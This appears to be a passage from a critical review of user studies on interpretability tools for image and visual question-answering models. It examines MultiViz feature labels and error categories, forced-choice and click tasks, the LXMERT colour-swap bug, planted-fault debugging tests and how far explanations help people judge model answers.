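| One random example, with highlights on the words and regions that activate the feature | 0.18 | 1.74 |
| + the three examples that activate the feature most and the three that activate it least, without highlights | 0.60 | 3.67 |
| + highlights on those six examples | 0.69 | 4.50 |

Most of the improvement came from the extra examples, which account for 0.42 of the 0.51 rise in agreement (82%) and 1.93 of the 2.76-point rise in confidence (70%). The highlights account for the rest, but they may look less useful than they are because they came last, when there was less left to gain.

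Still, 0.09 is a very small difference for an experiment of this size. Five people form 10 pairs, so 12 features give 120 pairs of labels. If chance agreement is low, as it is when there are many possible labels, a difference of 0.09 corresponds to only about ten pairs. A single feature could account for most of them. In one published example, three people in the group without highlights thought the feature related to questions about materials and two thought it related to household objects, so at most four of the 10 pairs agreed. In the group that saw highlights on "counter", "countertop" and "wall", all five people chose materials, so all 10 pairs agreed, at least six more than without highlights.

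Highlights could matter in principle because several explanations often fit the same pictures, and a highlight can rule some of them out. For example, Liang and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest examples show people with sports equipment. The highlights cover the person holding the equipment, so participants can reasonably name that person as what the feature represents. If the highlights had covered the ground, the same photographs would have suggested "outdoor ground".

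Agreement varied widely between features, which the average of 0.69 doesn't show. When shown all the displays, all five people agreed on 7 of the 12 features, which gives 70 agreeing pairs. An alpha of 0.69 implies about 85 agreeing pairs, so only about 15 of the 50 pairs agreed on the other five features.

The paper reports the number of items inconsistently, as 20 datapoints per group in the main text but 12 scored features in the appendix. The appendix is probably right, because it also reports 180 labels, which is 15 people times 12 features.

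### How grouping the labels affects agreement

People rarely choose exactly the same words, so Liang and colleagues sorted the 180 labels by hand into 29 concepts before calculating agreement. For example, "things to wear", "t-shirts" and "clothes" all became "clothes". Some such sorting is unavoidable, but it can change the result a lot.

Suppose five people describe a feature as "clothes", "t-shirts", "things to wear", "sleeves" and "fabric". If all five labels count as clothes, all 10 pairs agree. If "fabric" counts as a material, six pairs agree. If each wording counts as its own concept, no pairs agree. Alpha partly corrects for the effect of broader concepts, because they also raise chance agreement, but the correction is small when there are many concepts.

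The 29 concepts vary in how broad they are. "Food" and "pizza" are separate, as are "kitchen" and "rooms in house", so two people with nearly the same idea could count as disagreeing. "None" is also on the list, so five people who all failed to find a meaning would count as agreeing perfectly. The paper doesn't report whether the people who sorted the labels knew which group each label came from. If they did, they may have unintentionally merged labels from the full tool more generously.

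Even with perfect sorting, agreement among participants may show only that the examples resemble each other. If we picked three questions about kitchen counters ourselves and showed them to five people, they would probably all say "kitchen counters", although no feature was involved. To find out whether a label describes the feature, researchers have to test it on inputs that participants haven't seen.

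### Choosing between two new photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a task that tests whether people can tell what a feature represents. Participants see nine reference images on one side of the screen that strongly activate the feature and nine on the other side that activate it very weakly. Between them are two new photographs, and participants choose the one that also strongly activates the feature. Random guessing in this "forced choice" task gives 50% accuracy.

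The researchers tested synthetic images, a popular way to display what a feature responds to. Software makes them by repeatedly adjusting an image's pixels to increase the feature's activation. The resulting images can be hard to interpret. For comparison, some trials used ordinary photographs as references, and others had no references. The model was GoogLeNet, an early image classifier.

In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs as references. With photographs, they were more confident and, on average, 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. Without references, they chose correctly close to 50% of the time, so the new photographs alone gave them no shortcut like Ana's.

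In a second experiment, 23 participants again scored higher with photographs (91%) than with synthetic images (72%). People with experience of this kind of network did no better than laypeople. Scores fell to 73% for photographs and 64% for synthetic images when participants saw just one strongly activating reference image and no weakly activating ones.

Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could, partly by taking the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the feature's activations. The scores are therefore closer to an upper limit than to typical performance. They also report that they were often surprised when participants found the right photograph, and could not say how they had done it.

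### More models and harder photographs

Larger models might have features that are easier to understand, because they have more units (built-in features, such as a layer's output channels) and each unit may not have to represent several things. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with the same forced choice. More than 1,900 crowd workers judged 767 units from nine image models. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and two were trained with CLIP on 400 million captioned images.

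Scale made no practical difference to workers' scores. With photographs as references, workers scored about 80% for every model, though slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet. Photographs again helped more than synthetic images.

The 80% score also depends on using extreme photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models, one of them trained with CLIP, but chose new photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation rather than the very top. These photographs still activate the unit more strongly than about 99% of the dataset, but scores dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell close to chance when they were synthetic images. People had learned to recognise the unit's few strongest images but knew much less about how it usually behaves.

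The labels in the MultiViz study may have the same weakness, because participants based them largely on the three strongest examples. For instance, "material" might fit those three questions but poorly describe what activates the feature in the rest of the dataset.

### Scoring above chance without the explanation

Another problem with the forced choice is that participants can sometimes find the right photograph by elimination. If the weakly activating references show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, participants can infer that the other is the answer without knowing what the feature responds to.

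In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues measured how much this matters. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking (25,000th out of 50,000), which contain almost no information about the feature. If the task measured only whether people understood the feature, participants should have scored 50%.

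For ResNet-50, an image classifier that Zimmermann and colleagues had also tested, 62 participants scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials. For ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, 46 participants scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials. Both results are significantly above 50%. Borowski and colleagues could not have noticed this with their baseline. They had removed both kinds of reference image, so participants could not answer by elimination.

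The difference between the models' baselines is a bigger problem than the inflated scores because it makes comparisons unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own (the paper gives 27), so the ranking reverses.

However, the reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. A model with a higher baseline also has less room to improve. ResNet-50 gained 23 of a possible 40 points (57.5%) and ViT-B/32 gained 26.4 of a possible 46.4 (56.9%), so the two are practically equal by that measure. The control is good evidence that ResNet-50's published lead doesn't mean much, but weak evidence that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

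### Clicking and describing

Participants in a forced-choice task can answer by eliminating the wrong option, so Colin and colleagues replaced it with two other tasks. In both, participants first saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps of where the feature was active in each photograph. In one task, they then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence.

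The researchers also tested features from a sparse autoencoder instead of single units, which are hard to name because they often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations by combining a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a feature that ideally corresponds to one recognisable thing, but this isn't guaranteed. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that the usual automatic scores for such features in vision models don't correlate with one another, and they note that studies often skip testing the features on people.

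The study covered six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B are supervised models, trained on labelled images. The other four are foundation models, trained on broad data so that people can adapt them to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. All four are about the size of ViT-B, so ViT-B is the fair supervised model to compare them with. The analysis includes 13,400 responses from 377 online participants, after the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or other quality criteria. The study tested about 6,000 features across the six models, far more than the forced-choice studies had.

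To score a click, the researchers compared it with a heatmap of the feature's true activity in the new image. Let p be the share of pixels with a heatmap value no higher than the clicked pixel's, and let m be the corresponding share for the average heatmap value. Then

score = 0.5 × p/m, if p is less than m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

A click on a spot of average activity scores 0.5, and a click on the most active pixel scores 1. If the feature is active in one small area, so that 80% of pixels are below average (m = 0.8), a click on a pixel more active than 90% of the image (p = 0.9) scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1/0.2, or 0.75. If the activity is spread out and m is 0.5, a click with the same p scores 0.9. A click must therefore be more precise to get the same score when the feature's activity is concentrated.

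Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as the chance level, but people who click at random will not always average 0.5. With m = 0.8, random clicks land below average 80% of the time and above it 20% of the time. These clicks score an average of 0.25 and 0.75 respectively, so the overall average is 0.35. The scale therefore has the same reference point for every model, but the score expected from guessing can differ, and features with concentrated activity are scored somewhat too low.

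Software scored the descriptions, so nobody had to sort labels by hand. A CLIP model scored plausibility by measuring how well each description matched the most active parts of the nine photographs. A description of some other feature would score about 0.19, and scores rarely go much above 0.3. A language model scored agreement by measuring how similar in meaning different people's descriptions of the same feature were. Unlike alpha, this measure isn't corrected for chance.

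| Model | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 0.803 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 0.860 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on clicks, plausibility and agreement. Training with text doesn't seem to be the reason, since DINOv2 and DINOv3, which are trained without text, also scored lower.

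### How solid is the gap?

The plausibility result held when the researchers rescored everything with six other models, in case a CLIP model favoured descriptions of CLIP's own features. ViT-B scored higher than the four foundation models every time, and SigLIP came last even when SigLIP did the scoring.

The click result is less certain, because the heatmaps used as ground truth only estimate where a feature is active. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. Its leads over DINOv2 and SigLIP remained large.

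A bigger concern is that the study reports no baseline group that clicked without seeing the displays. Many photographs have one obvious main object, and a person who always clicks on it may score well without knowing anything about the feature. This shortcut would work best for models whose features tend to respond to the main object, which may well be true of supervised models because they learned to name it. If so, some of ViT-B's lead could come from where its features are active and not from how well people understood them. A baseline group would have shown how much of the lead came from this, as the control with uninformative images did for the forced choice.

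The dictionary is another source of uncertainty. When the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on each model, only about half of the features of CLIP and DINOv3 had a reasonably close match in the new dictionary, compared with 80% for ViT-B. But leaving out the unmatched features changed the click scores by at most 0.033, and both supervised models still outperformed all four foundation models.

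Colin and colleagues also looked for model properties that correlate with high scores. Models whose features were active in small areas scored higher on all three measures, and the correlation with the click score was 0.91. The click formula penalizes these features, so it can't have created this pattern. Image classification accuracy did not correlate significantly with any of the measures, and the researchers conclude that a model's capability is a poor predictor of its interpretability. That conclusion is too strong. The correlation between classification accuracy and plausibility was −0.60, which would be substantial if it were real, but six models are too few to tell it apart from chance.

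### Confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy

Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features (3.68 on average), but DINOv2 had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement, and only SigLIP had less plausible descriptions. Overall, confidence correlated weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30), so it can't replace a test of whether people are right. Confidence isn't always misleading, though, since the differences between models were small and ViT-B had the second-highest confidence and scored well on every other measure.

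This affects how we read the MultiViz study, where confidence was one of only two measures. The rise in confidence from 1.74 to 4.50 is far larger than any difference between the six vision models. It probably means that the examples gave people some basis for their labels, but we can't tell from it whether those labels were correct.

### Features that depend on the question

The forced-choice and click experiments all tested models or parts of models that process only images. CLIP and SigLIP were also trained on text, and many VLMs use encoders like theirs to process images, so the results are relevant to that part of a VLM. But these encoders produce their features before the model combines the image with a question. LXMERT's "material" feature, by contrast, depends on the question, so participants can't test their label for it by looking at new photographs alone.

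The forced choice could be adapted to such features. Participants could see a photograph of a kitchen with two questions, "What is the counter made of?" and "How many stools are there?", and choose which question activates the feature more strongly when paired with the photograph. Because both questions share the photograph, participants couldn't rely on the picture alone. Nobody appears to have run this test on a current VLM, although the activations would be easy to compute for any model with public weights.

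## Can people reliably sort a model's errors by cause?

When a VQA model gives a wrong answer, a developer has to decide what to fix. If the model never detected the object in question, it may need a better image encoder. If it detected every object and then miscounted them, a new encoder would probably change little. Liang and colleagues tested whether MultiViz helps people tell such cases apart by asking them to sort errors into three categories:

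- a perception error, where the model fails to recognise something in the image or in the question, taken by itself;
- a cross-modal interaction error, where it fails to connect the words with the right part of the image;
- a prediction error, where it perceives and connects everything correctly but still gives the wrong answer.

In the published examples, a model made a perception error when its object detector missed a thin red streak. It made an interaction error when it connected the word "creamy" to a piece of carrot. It made a prediction error when it found the right chair and connected it to the word "chair" but still gave the wrong answer.

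### The pizza example

LXMERT gets its visual input from a separate network called Faster R-CNN, which detects objects in the photograph, draws a box around each one and passes on a numerical description of what is in the box. People using MultiViz can look at these boxes to see what the detector found.

One of LXMERT's errors was on a question about a pizza. Participants could see that one of the boxes contained the pizza, so the detector had not missed it. They could then request the second-order gradient for the word "pizza", and the boxes it marked showed that the model had connected the word to the pizza in the picture. The only remaining possible cause was the prediction stage, which all five participants chose.

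In another example, the tool highlighted "man" and "jeans" in the question, but none of the marked boxes contained the man's jeans. Participants agreed this was an interaction error.

In effect, people can sort errors with two checks. If no box contains the relevant object, they call it a perception error. If a box does contain it but the model hasn't connected that box to the word, they call it an interaction error. They call any other error a prediction error.

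### Agreement with and without the tool

For each of two datasets, ten people in two groups of five sorted the model's errors by cause. One group had the full MultiViz page and could request the second-order gradient for any words. The other group saw only the image, the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, which gave them little to base a diagnosis on.

On VQA 2.0, participants sorted 23 randomly chosen LXMERT errors. On CLEVR, they sorted 10 errors by CNN-LSTM-SA, the weaker of the two models in the CLEVR faithfulness check. As in the feature study, the main text gives 20 items per group, but the counts here come from the more detailed appendix, which is probably right. Before the task, an instructor explained the categories and went through one extra error with participants. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

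| Dataset | What participants saw | Agreement (alpha) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | No displays | 0.14 | 2.15 |
| VQA 2.0 | MultiViz | 0.60 | 4.21 |
| CLEVR | No displays | 0.05 | 2.72 |
| CLEVR | MultiViz | 0.67 | 4.12 |

If the three categories are about equally common, two people choosing at random will agree a third of the time. An alpha of 0.14 then means that about 43% of pairs agreed, and an alpha of 0.60 means that about 73% did. This is a large improvement, but the exact values are uncertain because there were so few people and errors.

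Klaus Krippendorff recommended relying on labels only if alpha is at least 0.800, and drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.800. By this standard, the VQA labels are too unreliable even for tentative conclusions, and the CLEVR labels are right at the 0.667 limit. But these thresholds are conventions for researchers who want to use the labels as data. A developer who just needs a first idea of where to look can use less reliable labels.

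Liang and colleagues used the labels as data. On VQA 2.0, participants classified an average of 8.8 of the 23 errors as perception errors, 6.8 as interaction errors and 7.4 as prediction errors. Because perception and interaction errors together make up 68% of the total, the researchers conclude that most of LXMERT's errors come from misunderstanding basic concepts and connections rather than from faulty reasoning. However, people who chose at random among the three categories would also put about two thirds of the errors in those two.

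On CLEVR, participants classified an average of 6 of the 10 errors as interaction errors. Liang and colleagues find this plausible because the model processes the image and the question separately until a late stage. But in their faithfulness check on this model, the second-order gradient was strongest on the right object in only 21.2% of cases. The model answers 68.5% of questions correctly, so it must often be right even when the gradient is strongest on the wrong object. Participants saw only errors. Including a few correct answers would have shown them that this apparent sign of an interaction error also appears when the model answers correctly.

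### Why agreement does not establish accuracy

As with the feature labels, there was no ground truth, so Liang and colleagues relied on how much participants agreed with each other and how confident they were. But a tool can raise agreement just by giving everyone the same clue, even if the clue is misleading.

A group that agrees less can be more accurate. Suppose the three categories are equally common, and a display makes all five people in a group mistake perception errors for prediction errors. They always agree, so alpha is 1, but they are right about only two thirds of the errors. Now suppose five people without the display are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two of them will agree on about 66% of the errors, which gives an alpha of only 0.49.

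Heatmaps can mislead everyone in the same way. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) compared image classifiers trained to rely on a small tag, pasted onto the training pictures of one class, with classifiers that didn't use it. The study measured how closely each classifier's heatmaps of tagged pictures resembled a map marking only the tag, where 1 means identical. For dog breeds, the four heatmap methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 when the classifier used the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 when it didn't. Five people who see a brightly highlighted tag will probably all conclude that the model relies on it, whether or not it does.

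### Do the three categories exclude one another?

Some errors belong in more than one category. If the detector misses the man's jeans, LXMERT has no box to connect with the word "jeans", so both perception and interaction have failed. Participants had to choose one category, so two people who both understood the error could still disagree. They could avoid this by always naming the earliest stage that failed, but the published task description doesn't include such a rule.

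Also, a box around an object shows only that the detector found something there, not that the model perceived the object correctly. The numbers the detector passes on could still represent a green apple as red. On the displays, this would look exactly like a prediction error, because the apple has a box and the model has connected the word "apple" to it. The prediction category therefore includes both reasoning failures and perception failures that the boxes don't reveal.

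### The swapped colours in LXMERT

While debugging LXMERT, Liang and colleagues fitted a linear model to predict LXMERT's wrong answers from its features, then selected the five features that most strongly indicated an error. Three people inspected these features with MultiViz and found that two of the features consistently had to do with questions about colour.

LXMERT did especially poorly on questions where "blue" was either the correct answer or the model's answer. It got only 5.5% of them right, and these mistakes made up 8.8% of all its errors. The displays often showed that the model had found the right object and connected it to the right words, so the researchers attributed these errors to the prediction stage.

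They then read the source code and found a bug in the image preprocessing of a popular version of LXMERT distributed by Hugging Face. The code reversed the order of each pixel's red, green and blue values, so orange (255, 165, 0) became bright blue (0, 165, 255). This matches the published examples, in which LXMERT answered "blue" when the correct answer was "orange" and vice versa. White, grey and black are unaffected because their three values are equal.

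Liang and colleagues present the case as a success for the tool, which they say correctly located the bug at the prediction stage. But the colours were already wrong when the detector received the image, so the fault lies before all three stages. Given those pixels, "blue" was a sensible answer for an orange object, and the rest of the model may have worked as intended. Of the three categories, perception is the closest, because it covers failures to recognise some aspect of a single input.

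The best defence of the categories is that they describe where an error becomes visible, not where it originates. The displays helped rule out a missed object and a wrong connection, so it is reasonable to call what remains a prediction error. The tool also led the researchers to the bug, but the useful clue was that the errors involved colour. The choice of stage could easily have misled them. A developer who took it literally would have tried to repair the end of the network, as Liang and colleagues first did.

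The bug could also help check the sorting study. If the 23 errors in that study were typical of LXMERT's mistakes, about two involved blue. These would be the only errors in the set with a known cause, so it would be useful to know how participants classified them.

### Did retraining confirm the diagnosis?

Liang and colleagues first tried to repair LXMERT by retraining its last layer on 500 additional questions. They compared five ways of choosing these questions, ran each one ten times, and tested the retrained models on about 60,000 other questions. Of these test questions, 1,729 had "blue" as either the correct answer or LXMERT's original answer.

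| How they chose the 500 questions | Change in accuracy on blue questions (points) | Change in overall accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Questions the model was least certain about | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Two features unrelated to colour | +2.5 | +0.1 |
| One colour feature and one unrelated feature | +27.5 | +1.0 |
| Two colour features | +30.5 | +1.2 |

The researchers chose the questions that activated a feature most strongly, in either direction. When they used the two colour features, accuracy on blue questions rose from about 6% to more than 36%. Choosing the questions that LXMERT was least certain about did not improve accuracy on blue questions, because the model was confident in its wrong colours and this method therefore missed those questions.

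The unrelated features are the most informative comparison. The same procedure gained only 2.5 points with them, so the improvement depends on the colour features in particular. This is better evidence than agreement because the test could have failed. If people had misidentified the colour features, there would have been no reason for those two to help with blue questions more than the others did.

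But the test confirms only that the errors involved colour, not that they arose at the prediction stage. Retraining the last layer can teach LXMERT to answer "orange" when its features indicate blue. This compensates for the swapped colours without removing the bug, so it can work even if the bug is at the beginning of the network.

It's also unclear whether anyone needed MultiViz to find the problem. A simple table of LXMERT's accuracy for each answer would have shown that something was wrong with blue. A developer could then have retrained the model on questions that contain the word "color". Liang and colleagues did not compare MultiViz with this option, so we don't know whether the features select better questions than a keyword search.

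### Can people find a planted fault?

Researchers can know the cause of an error if they create the fault themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, did this with a classifier for ten dog breeds. Besides a sound classifier, they tested four faulty conditions:

- a classifier trained on random labels;
- a classifier whose last layer they had reset to random values;
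- a classifier trained with each breed on its own background, such as beagles in a canyon and chihuahuas against a blue sky;
- the sound classifier, applied to breeds it had never seen.

The 54 participants, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, played the role of quality testers at a company that sells such classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps from one of three methods. They then rated whether the classifier was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

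Participants firmly rejected the classifier trained on random labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2 depending on the heatmap method. However, the reasons they gave showed that they relied mostly on the predicted breeds, not the heatmaps. The same was true for the reset layer and the unfamiliar breeds. People can recognize an obvious error, such as a pug labeled as a Saint Bernard, without a heatmap.

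The swapped backgrounds are a better test of heatmaps. A classifier that relies on the canyon instead of the dog will still label the beagle correctly as long as the beagle is in the canyon, so the predicted breeds don't reveal the error.

| Heatmap method | Average rating, sound classifier | Average rating, classifier that relies on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
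| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from heatmaps. That conclusion seems too strong for Gradient and SmoothGrad, where participants rated the defective classifier much lower than the sound one. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the defective one slightly higher. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so the heatmaps may not explain the lower ratings, since some participants may have noticed that all the beagles were in a canyon.

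### Faults that nobody has warned them about

The 2022 study included a group without explanations and tested whether people can find a fault they don't know to look for. To verify each planted fault, Adebayo and colleagues added the misleading cue (such as the tag) to pictures without it and measured how often the classifier switched to the class associated with the cue. They considered a classifier defective if it switched more than 85% of the time and sound if it switched less than 10%.

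The 200 participants rated dog-breed classifiers on a similar scale. The researchers warned only some of them about possible misleading cues. Participants saw either only the predictions or one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept chosen in advance. The table gives the median ratings.

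| Explanation | No warning: sound | No warning: defective | Warning: sound | Warning: defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV gave the defective classifier a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective without a warning. But participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the defective classifier a median rating one point lower than the sound one, while those without explanations gave both a median of 4. The explanations seem to have made people somewhat more doubtful, though not enough to reject the classifier.

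The result for TCAV is also less encouraging than it looks, because TCAV can only test concepts that someone proposes. A developer who doesn't know what is wrong may never propose the right one.

Sorting errors into fixed categories has a similar limitation, because participants can't report a cause that isn't on the list. The 2020 study treats a mismatch in image preprocessing as a separate type of fault, but the MultiViz study had no such category, so a participant who correctly suspected that LXMERT had received an image with the wrong colours couldn't have reported that cause.

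### Guessing what the wrong answer was

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, obtained a ground truth differently. They showed crowd workers a photograph with its correct label, told them that a classifier had got it wrong, and asked which of five labels it had given. The other four were random, and the correct label was never an option, so Ana's strategy would not have helped. Some workers also saw five heatmaps made with three methods.

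In the first experiment, workers guessed correctly 73% of the time with heatmaps and 81% without them. But the two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions, with a separate group of workers for each. Workers again did worse with heatmaps, guessing correctly 63% of the time compared with 73% without them.

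Shen and Huang also sorted the photographs by the apparent cause of the error. These are the results of the second experiment:

| Apparent cause of the error | Photographs | Correct with heatmaps | Correct without heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused the object with one that looks similar | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| Used only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| Labelled a different object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
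| Relied on the surroundings | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| The "correct" label was probably wrong | 6 | 67% | 77% |

Nearly all of the overall drop comes from cases where objects look similar. Workers could usually solve these cases by choosing the option that most resembled the object, so the heatmaps added little and may have distracted them.

The drop for errors caused by the surroundings is more surprising, because a heatmap should be most useful when a classifier relies on the wrong part of the picture. In Colin and colleagues' husky and wolf experiment, heatmaps helped people notice that a classifier relied on the background. But those participants saw the same bias repeatedly, whereas the errors in Shen and Huang's photographs had many different causes. A single heatmap may not be enough for people to recognise a pattern. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because only 18 photographs were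 of this type.

Shen and Huang assigned the causes by inspecting the photographs, so the causes are educated guesses. They also note that showing several kinds of heatmap together may have made each less effective. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against this combination of displays, but weaker evidence against any single one.

### From a group of errors to a cause

A single error can have many explanations, so some tools look for groups of similar images, called slices, on which a model performs badly. A person then tries to work out what the images in a slice have in common.

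*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), an evaluation of slice discovery tools with human participants, shows why sorting a model's errors by cause is difficult. People formed different hypotheses about the same slice, and a description that fit most of the images in a slice could also fit images on which the model did not perform badly.

People can agree on the cause of a model's errors and still be wrong. Suppose a slice contains ten misclassified photographs, and eight of them show dogs in snow. Five people might agree that snow causes the errors, but the model may classify hundreds of other snowy photographs correctly, and the cause could be that the dogs are white. To find out, someone has to collect new photographs of snow and of white dogs and measure the model's accuracy on each.

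The colour diagnosis for LXMERT passes this kind of test, because Liang and colleagues measured accuracy on all the questions involving blue, not just the examples people had seen. A label like "interaction error" would be harder to test this way, since we can't use it to predict which other questions the model will get wrong.

When there is no such test, researchers can compare people's labels with a reference set. *DECODE* (2026) does this for a related task, diagnosing why an automatic description of a model's feature has failed. Three experts sorted these failures into categories by hand, and the author chose a reference label for each of 233 features without seeing the experts' labels. The experts scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on macro-F1, a measure that gives every category equal weight and equals 1 if all labels match the reference. When software extended each expert's labels to other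 features, the scores fell to between 0.23 and 0.29.

The experts' scores suggest that diagnosing failures is difficult even for people who know the subject. But the reference labels are also judgements, which the author made after consulting a language model's reasons. The scores therefore measure how far the experts agreed with a more careful reviewer, which is not quite the same as how often they were right.

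### Sorting the errors of current models

The MultiViz categories suit LXMERT because it has a separate object detector whose bounding boxes people can inspect. Many current VLMs instead divide the image into patches and process these together with the words. Without boxes to check for a missing object, it is harder to separate perception errors from interaction errors. Using another model to sort the errors, as *Test-Time Hinting* did with GPT-5, saves time but doesn't solve this problem, because GPT-5 could consistently assign the same wrong cause.

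Planted faults would also let researchers measure directly how accurately people identify the causes of a current model's errors, because the researchers would know the true causes. The LXMERT bug suggests an easy fault to start with. Researchers could swap the colour channels in some images and blur the relevant object in others, then keep the questions that the VLM had answered correctly before but now gets wrong. They could ask people with and without the tool what caused each error. Interaction and prediction errors would be harder to create, because researchers would have to damage one part of the model without affecting the others.

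## Do explanations help people judge whether an answer is right?

Someone who uses a VQA model normally sees its answer and has to decide whether to believe it. In many studies, participants therefore see the model's answer, often with an explanation, and say whether they think it is correct. (In failure prediction, they have to decide before they see the answer.)

### Three measures from one table

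Suppose Carla judges 100 of a model's answers, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. She then judges another 100 that are equally difficult, with an explanation next to each.

| | Accepts, no explanation | Rejects, no explanation | Accepts, with explanation | Rejects, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (70) | 42 | 28 | 49 | 21 |
| Wrong answers (30) | 9 | 21 | 12 | 18 |

User accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. Without explanations, Carla correctly accepts 42 answers and correctly rejects 21, so her accuracy is 63%. Her over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers she accepts, which is 9 out of 30, or 30%. Her under-reliance rate is the share of right answers she rejects, which is 28 out of 70, or 40%.

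With explanations, her accuracy rises to 67% and her under-reliance falls to 30%, but her over-reliance rises to 40%. She now accepts 10 points more of the right answers and 10 points more of the wrong ones. She is no better at telling them apart, and her accuracy went up only because most of the answers were right. If half of them had been wrong, she would have scored 65% both times. In general, if acceptance of right and wrong answers rises by the same d points and the model is right a share p of the time, then

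change in accuracy = d × (2p − 1)

which gives 10 × 0.4, or 4 points, in Carla's case.

In one experiment, written explanations seem to have improved people's accuracy without helping them tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that combined a photograph with the car's specifications. Some participants also saw what the system had concluded from the photograph alone and from the specifications alone, and some saw written explanations. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed, so agreement was no guide to whether the advice was right. Participants still followed the advice more often when they could see that the two agreed, and seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy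 by making people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. When advice is right 75% of the time, following it indiscriminately in an extra 1% of cases adds half a percentage point of accuracy.

### HIVE: accepting one prediction or choosing among four

The best-known experiments on this question tested image classifiers. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each, 950 in total. They compared four kinds of explanation:

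- Grad-CAM heatmaps;
- heatmaps from BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the image;
- prototypes from ProtoPNet, which compares parts of the image with small patches of its training pictures;
- prototypes from ProtoTree, which makes similar comparisons one after another in a decision tree.

In the agreement task, workers saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. Most of the studies used photographs of 200 bird species, because few workers would recognize them. The others used photographs of everyday objects from ImageNet.

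| Explanation and images | Believed when right | Believed when wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to believe even wrong predictions. The table shows that workers believed most of the wrong predictions, but not that the explanations were the reason. No group did the task without explanations, so we don't know how often workers would have believed a prediction anyway. The researchers left out such a group because they had hidden the names of the predicted classes, and without names or explanations workers would have had no basis for judging the predictions. But the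 group would have been useful for that reason, because its answers would have shown how often people say "correct" by default.

The Grad-CAM result is also less surprising because workers weren't shown the species names. A worker who sees a heatmap highlighting a bird's wing, but not which species the classifier chose, can hardly tell whether the classifier was right.

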